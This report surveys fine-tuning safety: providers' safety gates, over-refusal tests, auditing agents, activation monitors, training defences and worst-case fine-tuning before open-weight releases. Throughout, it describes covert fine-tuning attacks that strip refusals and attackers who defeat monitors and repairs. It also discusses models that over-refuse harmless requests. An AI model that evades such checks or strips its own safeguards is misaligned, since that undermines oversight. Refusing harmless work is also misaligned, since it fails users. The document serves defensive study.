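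In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. A model trained on an earlier dataset had passed the safety evaluation. When the customer repeated that job with the same data, seed and settings, the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI "has rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job. The reply suggests a fault at OpenAI but doesn't explain it.

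Chance could also cause such reversals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gate sends 100 requests in each of 13 categories and allows 10% compliance. A model with a true rate of 5% in every category would fail any given category about 1.1% of the time. Its chance of failing at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0115)¹³ = 0.14

An acceptable model would therefore fail about one attempt in seven. This assumes that the categories are independent and that the platform uses new requests each time. The results would vary less if it reused its requests.

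Other complaints concern data screening. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had checked the file with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which detects harmful text, and it flagged nothing even at a very strict setting. Another customer, in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, found that the tool flagged hardly any examples in a file that OpenAI then blocked. Cohen complained that Microsoft rejected a file for violence although OpenAI's tool had not flagged it.

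These mismatches don't prove that the files were clean, because the public tool checks individual pieces of text, while OpenAI's screening also assesses whether a file would train the model to produce prohibited answers. But customers can't use the tool to predict the screening result, and OpenAI offers no public equivalent of the full check.

In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer named thomas11 reported that OpenAI had flagged a $500 fine-tuning job for harassment. The customer said the training material was for a specialised programming language and contained no negative words. Someone replied with an apology and asked the customer to submit a support request. The customer later wrote that, according to OpenAI's support chatbot, there was no charge because the job had failed.

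Screening might block data that would help a model stay safe. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, one user warned that OpenAI can reject a file for containing harmful requests paired with refusals. If that is right, a customer who adds such examples to preserve the model's refusals could fail the screening.

OpenAI tells users of Playground, its web tool for trying out models, that it tunes its moderation to miss as little harm as possible, even if that means flagging safe text. It may take the same approach to fine-tuning.

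### Over-refusal tests

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a refusal test, even though it is useless. An over-refusal test therefore measures how many harmless requests a model declines, often using requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, a widely used example, has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. A typical safe request might ask how to "kill" a computer program.

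The insurer needs both kinds of test, because a refusal rate for harmful requests doesn't show whether an assistant answers harmless questions about crime or refuses them all.

Partial answers need a rule here too. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses one test in which a model passes if it answers a harmless request fully or gives "safe partial compliance", meaning that it engages with the request but withholds anything dangerous. For XSTest, it combines both kinds of error in one figure:

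wrong rate = (250/450) × share of safe requests refused + (200/450) × share of unsafe requests answered

The share of safe requests refused includes partial refusals, while the share of unsafe requests answered counts only full compliance. Combining them into one wrong rate is convenient but can hide which kind of error a model makes. For example, a model that refuses 25 safe requests and answers 10 unsafe ones makes 35 errors, for a wrong rate of 7.8%. A model that refuses no safe requests and answers 35 unsafe ones has the same wrong rate but is much more dangerous. Testers should therefore keep the two rates separate.

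*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* adds a practical reason to include harmless requests. A broken test often shows that no attack succeeded, and testers are unlikely to look for a fault when the result is good. If the same test also shows the model refusing harmless requests, they have a reason to investigate.

### Why safe completions make refusal rates less useful

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company had previously trained models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could.

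The older method was sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, was asked twice for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. It answered the neutral version in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the neutral version, but it offered a checklist of questions for suppliers and pointed to professional standards.

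GPT-5's training rewarded each answer according to two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A safe general explanation might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward would be 0.6. Dangerous instructions get a reward of 0, however helpful they are, because their safety score is 0. These invented scores show why the model would learn to refuse less often without becoming more likely to give harmful answers.

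OpenAI also changed its rules on advice about crime. A question about the most effective methods of car thieves used to be close to prohibited. The model may now answer with a broad overview of well-known methods, but it should still refuse if the user expresses a clear intention to do harm.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intentions and 10 points on malicious ones. Its mistakes were also milder. On biology requests, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, but a controlled experiment with similar models also found that mistakes were less severe with the new method, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal acts.

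The refusal rate can misrepresent how fine-tuning has changed a model's safety. Suppose the original model gives a general overview of car theft and the fine-tuned version gives detailed instructions. Neither answer is a refusal, so the rate stays the same although the model has become dangerous. If the original refuses and the fine-tuned version gives the overview, the rate falls although nothing harmful has happened. To tell these cases apart, the judge has to assess how much an answer would help someone do harm. Yuan and colleagues used a four-level severity scale for this, from negligible to high.

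The models that OpenAI still lets customers fine-tune are older than this method, so the problem mainly affects GPT-5, which selected customers can fine-tune through Microsoft. If fine-tuned GPT-5 models have to pass Microsoft's release gate, the gate's measure of harmful answers suits them better than a count of refusals would.

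## What can catch or prevent what refusal tests miss?

A company that hosts fine-tuning can do more than test a model's answers to harmful requests, because it holds the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and it controls the training run. An AI agent with most of that access investigated fine-tuning jobs and flagged malicious models in 56% of audits and harmless ones in 1%. Two defences from 2026 that change the training cut harmful answers by more than two thirds in small models. But detection and prevention can each fail when the data or the training settings change.

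### The auditing agent

Checks that judge each training example separately have known limits. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) therefore had an AI agent examine the whole fine-tuning job. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions and tools but no extra training.

If it audited the motor insurer's claims assistant, the agent could:

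- read examples from the training file, or get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model, so that a few odd letters among 1,800 don't go unnoticed
- put the same question to the original model and the fine-tuned one and compare their answers
- run the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023 on either model, and adapt those requests to resemble the training data
- write and run short programs to analyse what it finds.

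The agent chooses the order, but starting with the file makes sense because it suggests what to test. If some of the letters coached claimants to exaggerate their injuries, the agent could ask both models for help with a false claim. If the original refused and the fine-tuned model helped, the training was probably responsible.

The audit ends with a written report and a risk score from 0 to 10. A score of 0–2 means minimal risk, 7–8 means clear evidence of problematic answers, and 9–10 means severe and systematic failures. The provider picks a threshold and treats any fine-tuning job that scores at or above it as malicious.

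To test this, Egler and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, eight malicious and five harmless. The agent audited each one 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often it flagged the malicious models when the researchers set the threshold to allow different rates of false alarms.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
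|---|---|---|---|
| The 330 harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questions and adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The first row is close to an ordinary refusal test, which missed about four in five malicious models at a 1% false alarm rate. Letting the agent read the file and then adapt the harmful requests more than doubled that detection rate. With all its tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. But when no false alarms were allowed, the full set of tools did much worse than a smaller set.

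The 1% figure is also rough, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. Those audits covered only five different models. If the true rate were 3%, 100 independent audits would produce at most one false alarm about a fifth of the time.

An audit with just the file and the questions took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job itself. But that set-up detected only 20.3% of malicious models, and the full set of tools takes longer and costs more. Egler and colleagues also ran ten of the cheap audits and gave the results to another agent, which could investigate further before setting the final score. This detected 49.4% of malicious models with no false alarms, though it would presumably cost at least ten times as much as one audit.

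The agent has more trouble with accidental damage. It often gave high scores to jobs with no harmful intent, sometimes for good reason. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. Flagging that model counts as a false alarm in the experiment because nobody meant any harm, but a provider might well want to know about those answers.

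Raising the threshold avoids such flags but also leaves the damage undetected. The 1% false alarm rate required a threshold of 9, so a job that scored 8 would pass even though the agent had found systematic problems. A provider could use two thresholds, sending the highest-scoring jobs to investigators and offering a repair to customers whose jobs score in the middle.

### What a 1% false alarm rate means for reviewers

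Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. Its auditor detects 60% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the two rates are close to those of the full auditing agent.

True flags = 10 × 0.60 = 6

False flags = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Share of flags that are malicious = 6 / 106 ≈ 6%

The provider can't sensibly block every job that the auditor flags, because it would turn away about 100 legitimate customers to stop six attackers. A person has to review each flagged job first. At an hour per job, 106 flags would take one reviewer less than three weeks, which is manageable. But about 17 of every 18 flagged jobs would be harmless, and a reviewer who keeps finding nothing may start to approve them too quickly. Some files will also contain confidential material, such as the insurer's medical letters. The reviewer would not see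 the other four malicious jobs, because the auditor would not flag them.

Fewer false alarms would help the reviewer more than better detection. If the auditor caught all 10 malicious jobs, only 9% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught six but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless jobs, 38% would be correct. If the actual false alarm rate were 3%, the auditor would produce about 300 false flags while catching the same six malicious jobs.

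This arithmetic applies to rare events. Accidental loss of refusals is probably much more common than attacks, so a larger share of flags for it would be correct. The response can also be milder than suspending the account, because the customer needs a safer model.

### Asking the model what it has learned

A newer method gets the fine-tuned model to describe its own training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then used low-rank adaptation to train one add-on that made all the copies report their own behaviour. A provider could attach this add-on to a customer's model and ask the model whether it does anything unusual with certain prompts.

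The researchers tried this on nine models covertly trained to comply with harmful requests. A summarising program used the models' replies to list the five most likely behaviours. The list included the right one in 57.8% of runs, and did so at least once for seven of the nine models. The result is encouraging because the add-on wasn't trained on any models like these. However, all nine models were malicious, so the test can't show how often the method would wrongly flag a harmless customer.

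Results also vary a lot between models. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a test of the same method on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, including one control with no hidden behaviour. The method reported the behaviour at rates ranging from 0% to 100%. A clean report is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and the method is more useful for giving an auditor ideas about what to test.

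### Monitors that read internal activations

A provider can also monitor a fine-tuned model after release. The November 2026 study of 138 models found that fine-tuned models usually still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, so a monitor can look for that signal in the model's activations, the numbers inside its layers.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) describes a linear probe trained on activations from several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. It compares the probe with three other monitors on seven harmless fine-tuning datasets and seven covert attacks. The table gives the range of accuracy for each monitor.

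| Monitor | Harmless datasets | Covert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the model's activations | 99.6–100% | 96.8–100% |
| The fine-tuned model, asked to check the text itself | 86.0–99.9% | 87.4–99.9% |
| A separate Claude model reading the text | 83.0–99.7% | 45.8–100% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 65.9–99.8% | 0–0.2% |

The probe was the only monitor that did well throughout. It also detected kinds of attack absent from its training data, although a probe trained without any covert attacks did much worse. Youstra and colleagues had not tested it against attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it.

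*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that probes also need less computation than text-based monitors, because a probe reuses what the model has already computed, while a text-based monitor has to process the output with another language model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes systems that run a probe on everything and send only suspicious conversations to a check that needs more computation. This helps with the base-rate problem that reviewers of fine-tuning jobs also face. Even at 99.6% accuracy, a monitor makes four mistakes in every thousand requests, and a busy assistant may handle thousands a day.

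A monitor built for the original model may not work on a customer's fine-tuned version. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in six original models, then applied them unchanged after fine-tuning each model on 100 harmful examples. The probes still tended to score harmful requests above harmless ones, but all the scores had shifted, so the old cut-off often no longer separated the two. Accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

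Resetting the cut-off with harmless requests helped only partly, raising average accuracy on new requests to Llama-3.1-8B from 60% to 71%. Youstra and colleagues' probe may have transferred better because they trained it on several fine-tuned models from the start. A provider would therefore need to train its monitor on a range of fine-tuned models and recheck it on each new one.

### Defences before, during and after training

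A provider that detects a damaged model still has to decide what to do with it. The provider could instead try to prevent the damage, by preparing the original model or changing how the customer's training runs, or try to repair the model afterward.

**Before training**, the provider can make harmful behaviour harder to learn. Training works by lowering a model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the answers in its examples. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, measured how far a small change in the weights could lower the loss on harmful examples:

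sharpness = harmful loss now − lowest harmful loss within a small change to the weights

They trained the original model to refuse harmful requests while keeping this sharpness low. Each harmful example in a customer's file should then change the weights only slightly.

The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 training examples, 80% of them maths problems and 20% harmful. They gave the model 699 harmful requests and measured the share of its answers that a moderation model flagged. Preparing the model this way cut that share from 23.9% to 13.0%, and maths accuracy rose from 10.9% to 16.0%.

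The provider does this work once for all its customers and doesn't need to see their data, but it has to guess what harmful data will look like. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) compared several defences of this type on Llama-3-8B, using different harmful data for the provider and the customer. These defences did substantially worse than the paper's own method on both safety and task accuracy, probably because they fitted the provider's examples too closely.

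It is also unclear what such a defence should preserve. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined two earlier defences. The combination produced the least harmful text of the methods they compared, but one of the two defences preserved more refusals when used alone. They used only ten prompts and one training run per method, so this is very weak evidence.

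**During training**, the provider can add a penalty for changes that go with harmful behaviour. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, based theirs on attention heads, the parts of a model that set how much each token draws on others. Many heads put a surprisingly large share of their attention on a single token, usually the first. For each head, the researchers compared this share when the model read harmful answers and when it read refusals:

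d = share with harmful answers − share with refusals

As they added harmful training data, d became positive in more heads. Their method discourages this by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the customer's task + λ × average of max(0, d)

A head adds to the penalty only if its d is above zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. With 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest maths problems, Surgery cut Llama-3-8B's harmful score from 27.6% to 8.9% and raised its maths accuracy from 64.7% to 68.5%. With no harmful examples, which is closer to the insurer's case, the harmful score fell from 15.1% to 5.5%. Training took 0.24 hours instead of 0.19.

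These results depend on the learning rate. At ten times the normal rate, the harmful score with Surgery was 23.3% and maths accuracy was 6.2%, though ordinary training also broke down at that rate. At a tenth of the normal rate, the harmful score with Surgery was 1.5%, but maths accuracy was 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training. A provider that used Surgery would have to limit the learning rates its customers could choose.

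Antibody also has a second stage that works during training. It gives each example a weight according to how likely the model finds the customer's answer compared with a refusal:

r = log(probability of the customer's answer / probability of a refusal)

weight = exp(r / τ) / sum of exp(r / τ) over the examples in the batch

The setting τ controls how much the weights differ. If a batch has one ordinary claim letter with r = 2 and one harmful example with r = −1, then with τ = 1 the letter gets 95% of the weight and the harmful example 5%, so the model learns mostly from the letter. The weighting relies on the model still preferring to refuse the harmful request, which is why the first stage also trains that preference to survive small harmful changes.

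Across four tasks, the complete method cut the average harmful score from 33.6% to 7.0% and raised average task performance from 62.6% to 63.5%. It did worst on varied instructions, the kind of data that weakened refusals most in the November study. The harmful score there was still 24.2%, and task performance fell from 61.4% to 58.1%. The insurer's letters also call for free-form replies, so the method would probably work less well for the insurer than it did on average.

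**After training**, the provider can try to restore the safety behavior the model lost. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to reverse the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. The rate of harmful answers fell to 0% in both the Llama and the Qwen models they tested, and scores on general tasks stayed broadly stable. However, that damage came from harmless data, and an attacker's training may be harder to undo.

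Other repairs need no further training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the direction in the original model's activations that is associated with refusal and writing it into the fine-tuned model's weights. *HyperSafe* (2026) warns that changing the weights after fine-tuning can make a model lose part of what it learned for the customer's task. Its method leaves the weights unchanged and adds a separate safety component for each fine-tuned model.

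| When | Method | Test | Harmful answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Antibody, first stage | Llama-2-7B, maths, 20% harmful data | 23.9% → 13.0% | 10.9% → 16.0% |
| Before and during | Antibody, complete | Llama-2-7B, average of four tasks, 20% harmful data | 33.6% → 7.0% | 62.6% → 63.5% |
| During | Surgery | Llama-3-8B, maths, 10% harmful data | 27.6% → 8.9% | 64.7% → 68.5% |
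| After | Ten safety examples | Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 after 100 harmless examples | 0% after repair | Broadly stable |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, data and judges differ. All the tests used fairly small models. The provider also controls the training run in each case, which makes its task easier than protecting released weights against tampering.

### Protecting the layers where refusals seem to sit

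Some defences try to keep a model safe by protecting or repairing a particular part of it, on the assumption that refusals depend on that part. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested this idea on six models from four families.

They fine-tuned each model on harmful examples until it stopped refusing. Then they ran the damaged model alongside the original and replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's, repeating this at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, refusals came back once the replaced layer was about halfway through the model. The layers up to that point looked like the ones to protect.

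So the researchers froze those layers and fine-tuned the original model again on 100 harmful examples. Llama then refused 0–1% of harmful requests, compared with 92–96% before any fine-tuning. The other five models refused at most 3%. In Llama, the damage had moved to unfrozen layers, and refusals now came back only when the researchers replaced activations at layer 27 or 28.

For all six models, freezing the layers did reduce the share of answers that the judge model, Llama Guard 3, rated as harmful. In one model, the share fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Many of the answers not rated harmful were neither refusals nor helpful. For example, when asked for a program to steal company data, the frozen Llama replied only that such a program would be illegal.

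Freezing also worked well against small amounts of harmful data. When 5% of a customer's 100 examples were harmful, Llama still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned the customer's task. At 15%, it refused only 8–14%. This defence could help an insurer that accidentally left a few bad letters in its file, but an attacker could include more harmful data.

The researchers also tested a repair that split fine-tuning's changes to the weights into components and removed the two largest. Across 12 damaged models, this raised the average refusal rate from 1% to 94%, with hardly any over-refusal. But the fine-tuning had been brief and had changed only the attention parts of each model. For Llama, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate in that setup, but only 74% when they trained more parts of the model and 35% when they trained for eight passes instead of three. Customers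 could make either change for ordinary reasons. The repair recovered none of the lost refusals when an attacker had planned for it.

Repair can also undo much of the improvement the customer gained from fine-tuning. In tests that mixed harmful and ordinary data, Lee and colleagues used the smallest repair that restored refusals. The repaired model kept 98% of the improvement in how well it predicted the customer's answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely its own writing matched them. The second measure is probably closer to what the insurer cares about.

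### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues turned these failures into five checks, which also expose gaps in the evidence for the other methods:

1. **Test it against an attacker who knows how it works.** Both freezing and repair fell to 0% refusals under such attacks. Youstra and colleagues left this test of their monitor for later work. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditing agent and failed, but they thought a more skilled attacker might succeed.
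2. **Report the range in which it works.** Freezing Llama's layers held at five harmful examples and failed by 100. The studies of Antibody and Surgery do vary the share of harmful data and the learning rate, and both defences weaken at high learning rates.
3. **Measure over-refusal.** One repair brought refusals of harmful requests back to 98%, but the model then refused 66% of harmless ones. The main results for Antibody and Surgery cover harmful answers and task performance, so they could miss this problem.
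4. **Compare it with a simple change of the same size.** Lee and colleagues tested a repair that used a supposed safety direction in the weights. Against attackers who had planned for a repair, it did no better than shrinking the whole fine-tuning change by the same amount.
5. **Give the provider a way to tell when it has failed.** The researchers built a warning system for their own repair, using 75 harmless fine-tuned models to set a 5% false alarm rate. It flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs, and ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, with no attempt to defeat the repair.

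## What should be tested before weights are released?

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer should find out how dangerous the model becomes once someone removes its refusals and trains it for harmful tasks. The developer should test the exact weights it plans to publish, give the model the tools an attacker would use, and decide beforehand which scores would stop the release. In August 2025 OpenAI published a test of this kind for its gpt-oss models, but did not disclose the scores that would have stopped the release. It is unclear whether Mistral, Amazon or the leading Chinese developers did the same for their 2026 releases.

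Developers have to test a model before releasing its weights because they can't check, filter or withdraw copies on other people's computers. A test of whether the published version refuses harmful requests provides little evidence of how those copies will behave, because users can fine-tune them. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on questions about creating biological threats. The version it planned to publish scored 0% because it refused to answer, while a fine-tuned version scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

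Partnership on AI had already suggested that developers fine-tune their own models to behave as badly as possible and test the results. It did so in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which followed a workshop in April 2024. It also relayed a proposal to hold models with released weights to a higher standard than hosted ones, since developers can do less to correct them later.

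### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find the most harm a skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed the attacker had expertise in machine learning and millions of dollars to spend on computing, and could train the model much further but not build one like it from scratch.

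The OpenAI researchers made several altered versions of the model and kept them private. One refused almost no harmful requests, and the training that removed its refusals could leave its general abilities intact. They trained two others to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in cybersecurity.

The researchers wanted to know whether any of these versions of gpt-oss came near "High" capability, a level defined in OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The policy also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers did no extra training for that because gpt-oss was far from the High level.

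To see how much the release would add to what anyone could already download, they also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, whose weights were public. They then compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High.

### Biology results

The table combines results from the study with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

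| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge relevant to creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the three downloadable rivals |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
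| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the three rivals |

The two expert scores are not comparable because the 80% is the score of the experts' most common answers, while the 36.4% is that of a strong individual in a group of 12.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then added realistic mistakes to them. Models could not find the answers by searching the web, so the test came closer to measuring whether they could help someone whose experiment had gone wrong. Even after extra training aimed at this weakness, gpt-oss did worse than the experts on both tests of laboratory procedures.

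SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. A developer that tested its model without web access could therefore underestimate how much the model could help an attacker who connected it to a search tool.

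### Cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find hidden text. They also used five simulated computer networks, where the model had to link several steps of an attack.

Fine-tuning helped little. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model's small gain over the original could have been due to chance, and it scored 3 percentage points below o3. None of the models completed any of the five networks unaided.

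The original gpt-oss never refused in the cybersecurity tests. It failed because of weaknesses in general competence, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too early. A more competent model with the same safety training could therefore be much more dangerous.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. But a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by raising k to a power, α:

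chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Suppose p is 5% and the attacker makes 12 attempts. If the attempts are independent, α is 1 and the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%. If α is 0.5, the chance is 16%.

The researchers used this formula to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection long before then. The number of attempts allowed in a test should therefore reflect the kind of attack the test represents.

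### The outside reviewers and the decision

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. For example, it added training data and a new test for finding errors in laboratory procedures.

METR (2025) described the limits of its role. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had it remove a reference to a confidential draft, but METR said this did not change its conclusions.

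METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share the numbers or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than experts on some tests and better on another, but they can't tell how close it came to OpenAI's thresholds.

The review also left out a plausible accident, which METR noted OpenAI had not asked it to consider. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research, make it more capable in a dangerous field and publish the new weights, which someone with far less skill or money could then misuse.

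OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to the decision. Outside reviewers improved the test, but OpenAI set the limit, judged the results and decided to release the weights.

### The moving baseline

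OpenAI justified the release partly by comparing gpt-oss with models that people could already download. SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, which was initially the main comparison. Other developers then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 while testing was still under way, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It concluded from its own follow-up tests that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what downloadable models could do in biology.

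That conclusion may be right, but gpt-oss had not become safer in the meantime. If every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose that a score of 60 on some test marks a dangerous model and the best downloadable model scores 45. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points more than the last, each can truthfully report a small advance, but the fifth model scores 60.

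Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. Developers would do that by setting a fixed limit, provided they don't raise it whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

The baseline has risen a lot since 2025. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo, which it released on 1 December, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 and other recent models with public weights. On Amazon's private software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4%, ahead of the 55.3% for GPT-5.5, a hosted OpenAI model much newer than o3. Although programming skill isn't the same as the ability to cause harm, a developer that used today's best downloadable models as its baseline could release a model far more capable than gpt-oss and still report little added risk.

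The comparison in OpenAI's study was also uneven because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its downloadable rivals. They therefore probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to the capabilities already available. But they may have underestimated the worst an attacker could do with it, because they had limited training data, used fairly simple tools and did not try to restore the biology material that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training data. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

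### Did developers run such tests in 2026?

On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened an API preview of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, and promised the weights for the end of the month. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Opening a hosted preview before releasing the weights makes sense because a company can still correct or withdraw the preview.

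However, the testers may not have had the final model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights, and that this training raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Results from early October might therefore not apply to the published weights. OpenAI's study had a milder form of this problem because it used a nearly final version of gpt-oss, with abilities similar to the published version's.

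It is unclear whether Mistral or its partners also tested Large 4 by fine-tuning it for harm. Such a test would be especially relevant because Mistral promotes the model for cybersecurity, and finding a weakness to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

Amazon announced Ergo with results in coding and office work, and invited customers to adapt the model with their own data. Amazon has a procedure for assessing severe risks. In January, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) reported testing Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite in three high-risk areas, including offensive cyber operations and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Ergo in the same way, or whether it tested versions fine-tuned for harm.

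Governments did some testing of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before Moonshot released its weights. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment on 23 July 2026, while the model was available only as a hosted service. In a simulated 32-step cyberattack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploited security flaws.

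Moonshot published the weights four days later. The assessment shows that K3 would already attempt such work with its original safety training, so removing refusals might change little, as with gpt-oss in cybersecurity. Further training could still make K3 more capable, and it is unclear whether Moonshot measured by how much. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek and Z.ai measured this for their own models.

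Developers have no common standard to meet. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) pointed out that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also criticised Meta for releasing its most advanced models at the time without a public assessment against its own safety policy.

### Can developers make weights resist alteration?

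If a worst-case fine-tuning test shows that altered copies would be dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private or try to make them harder to misuse. Tamper-resistant training, for example, is meant to make the model's safeguards withstand later fine-tuning.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, compared two such methods. Both balance protection against usefulness:

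total loss = protection loss + λ × loss on ordinary or safe answers

Here λ sets the weight of the second part.

One method, TAR, simulates an attack during training. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes it on harmful examples and measures how likely it is to give harmful answers rather than refuse. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that a copy attacked in the same way would still be more likely to refuse. After many rounds, the weights should be harder to corrupt with similar attacks.

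The other, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It compares two directions in which training could move the weights, one that improves harmful answers (g₁) and one that improves harmless answers (g₂). It measures their cosine similarity:

similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (length of g₁ × length of g₂)

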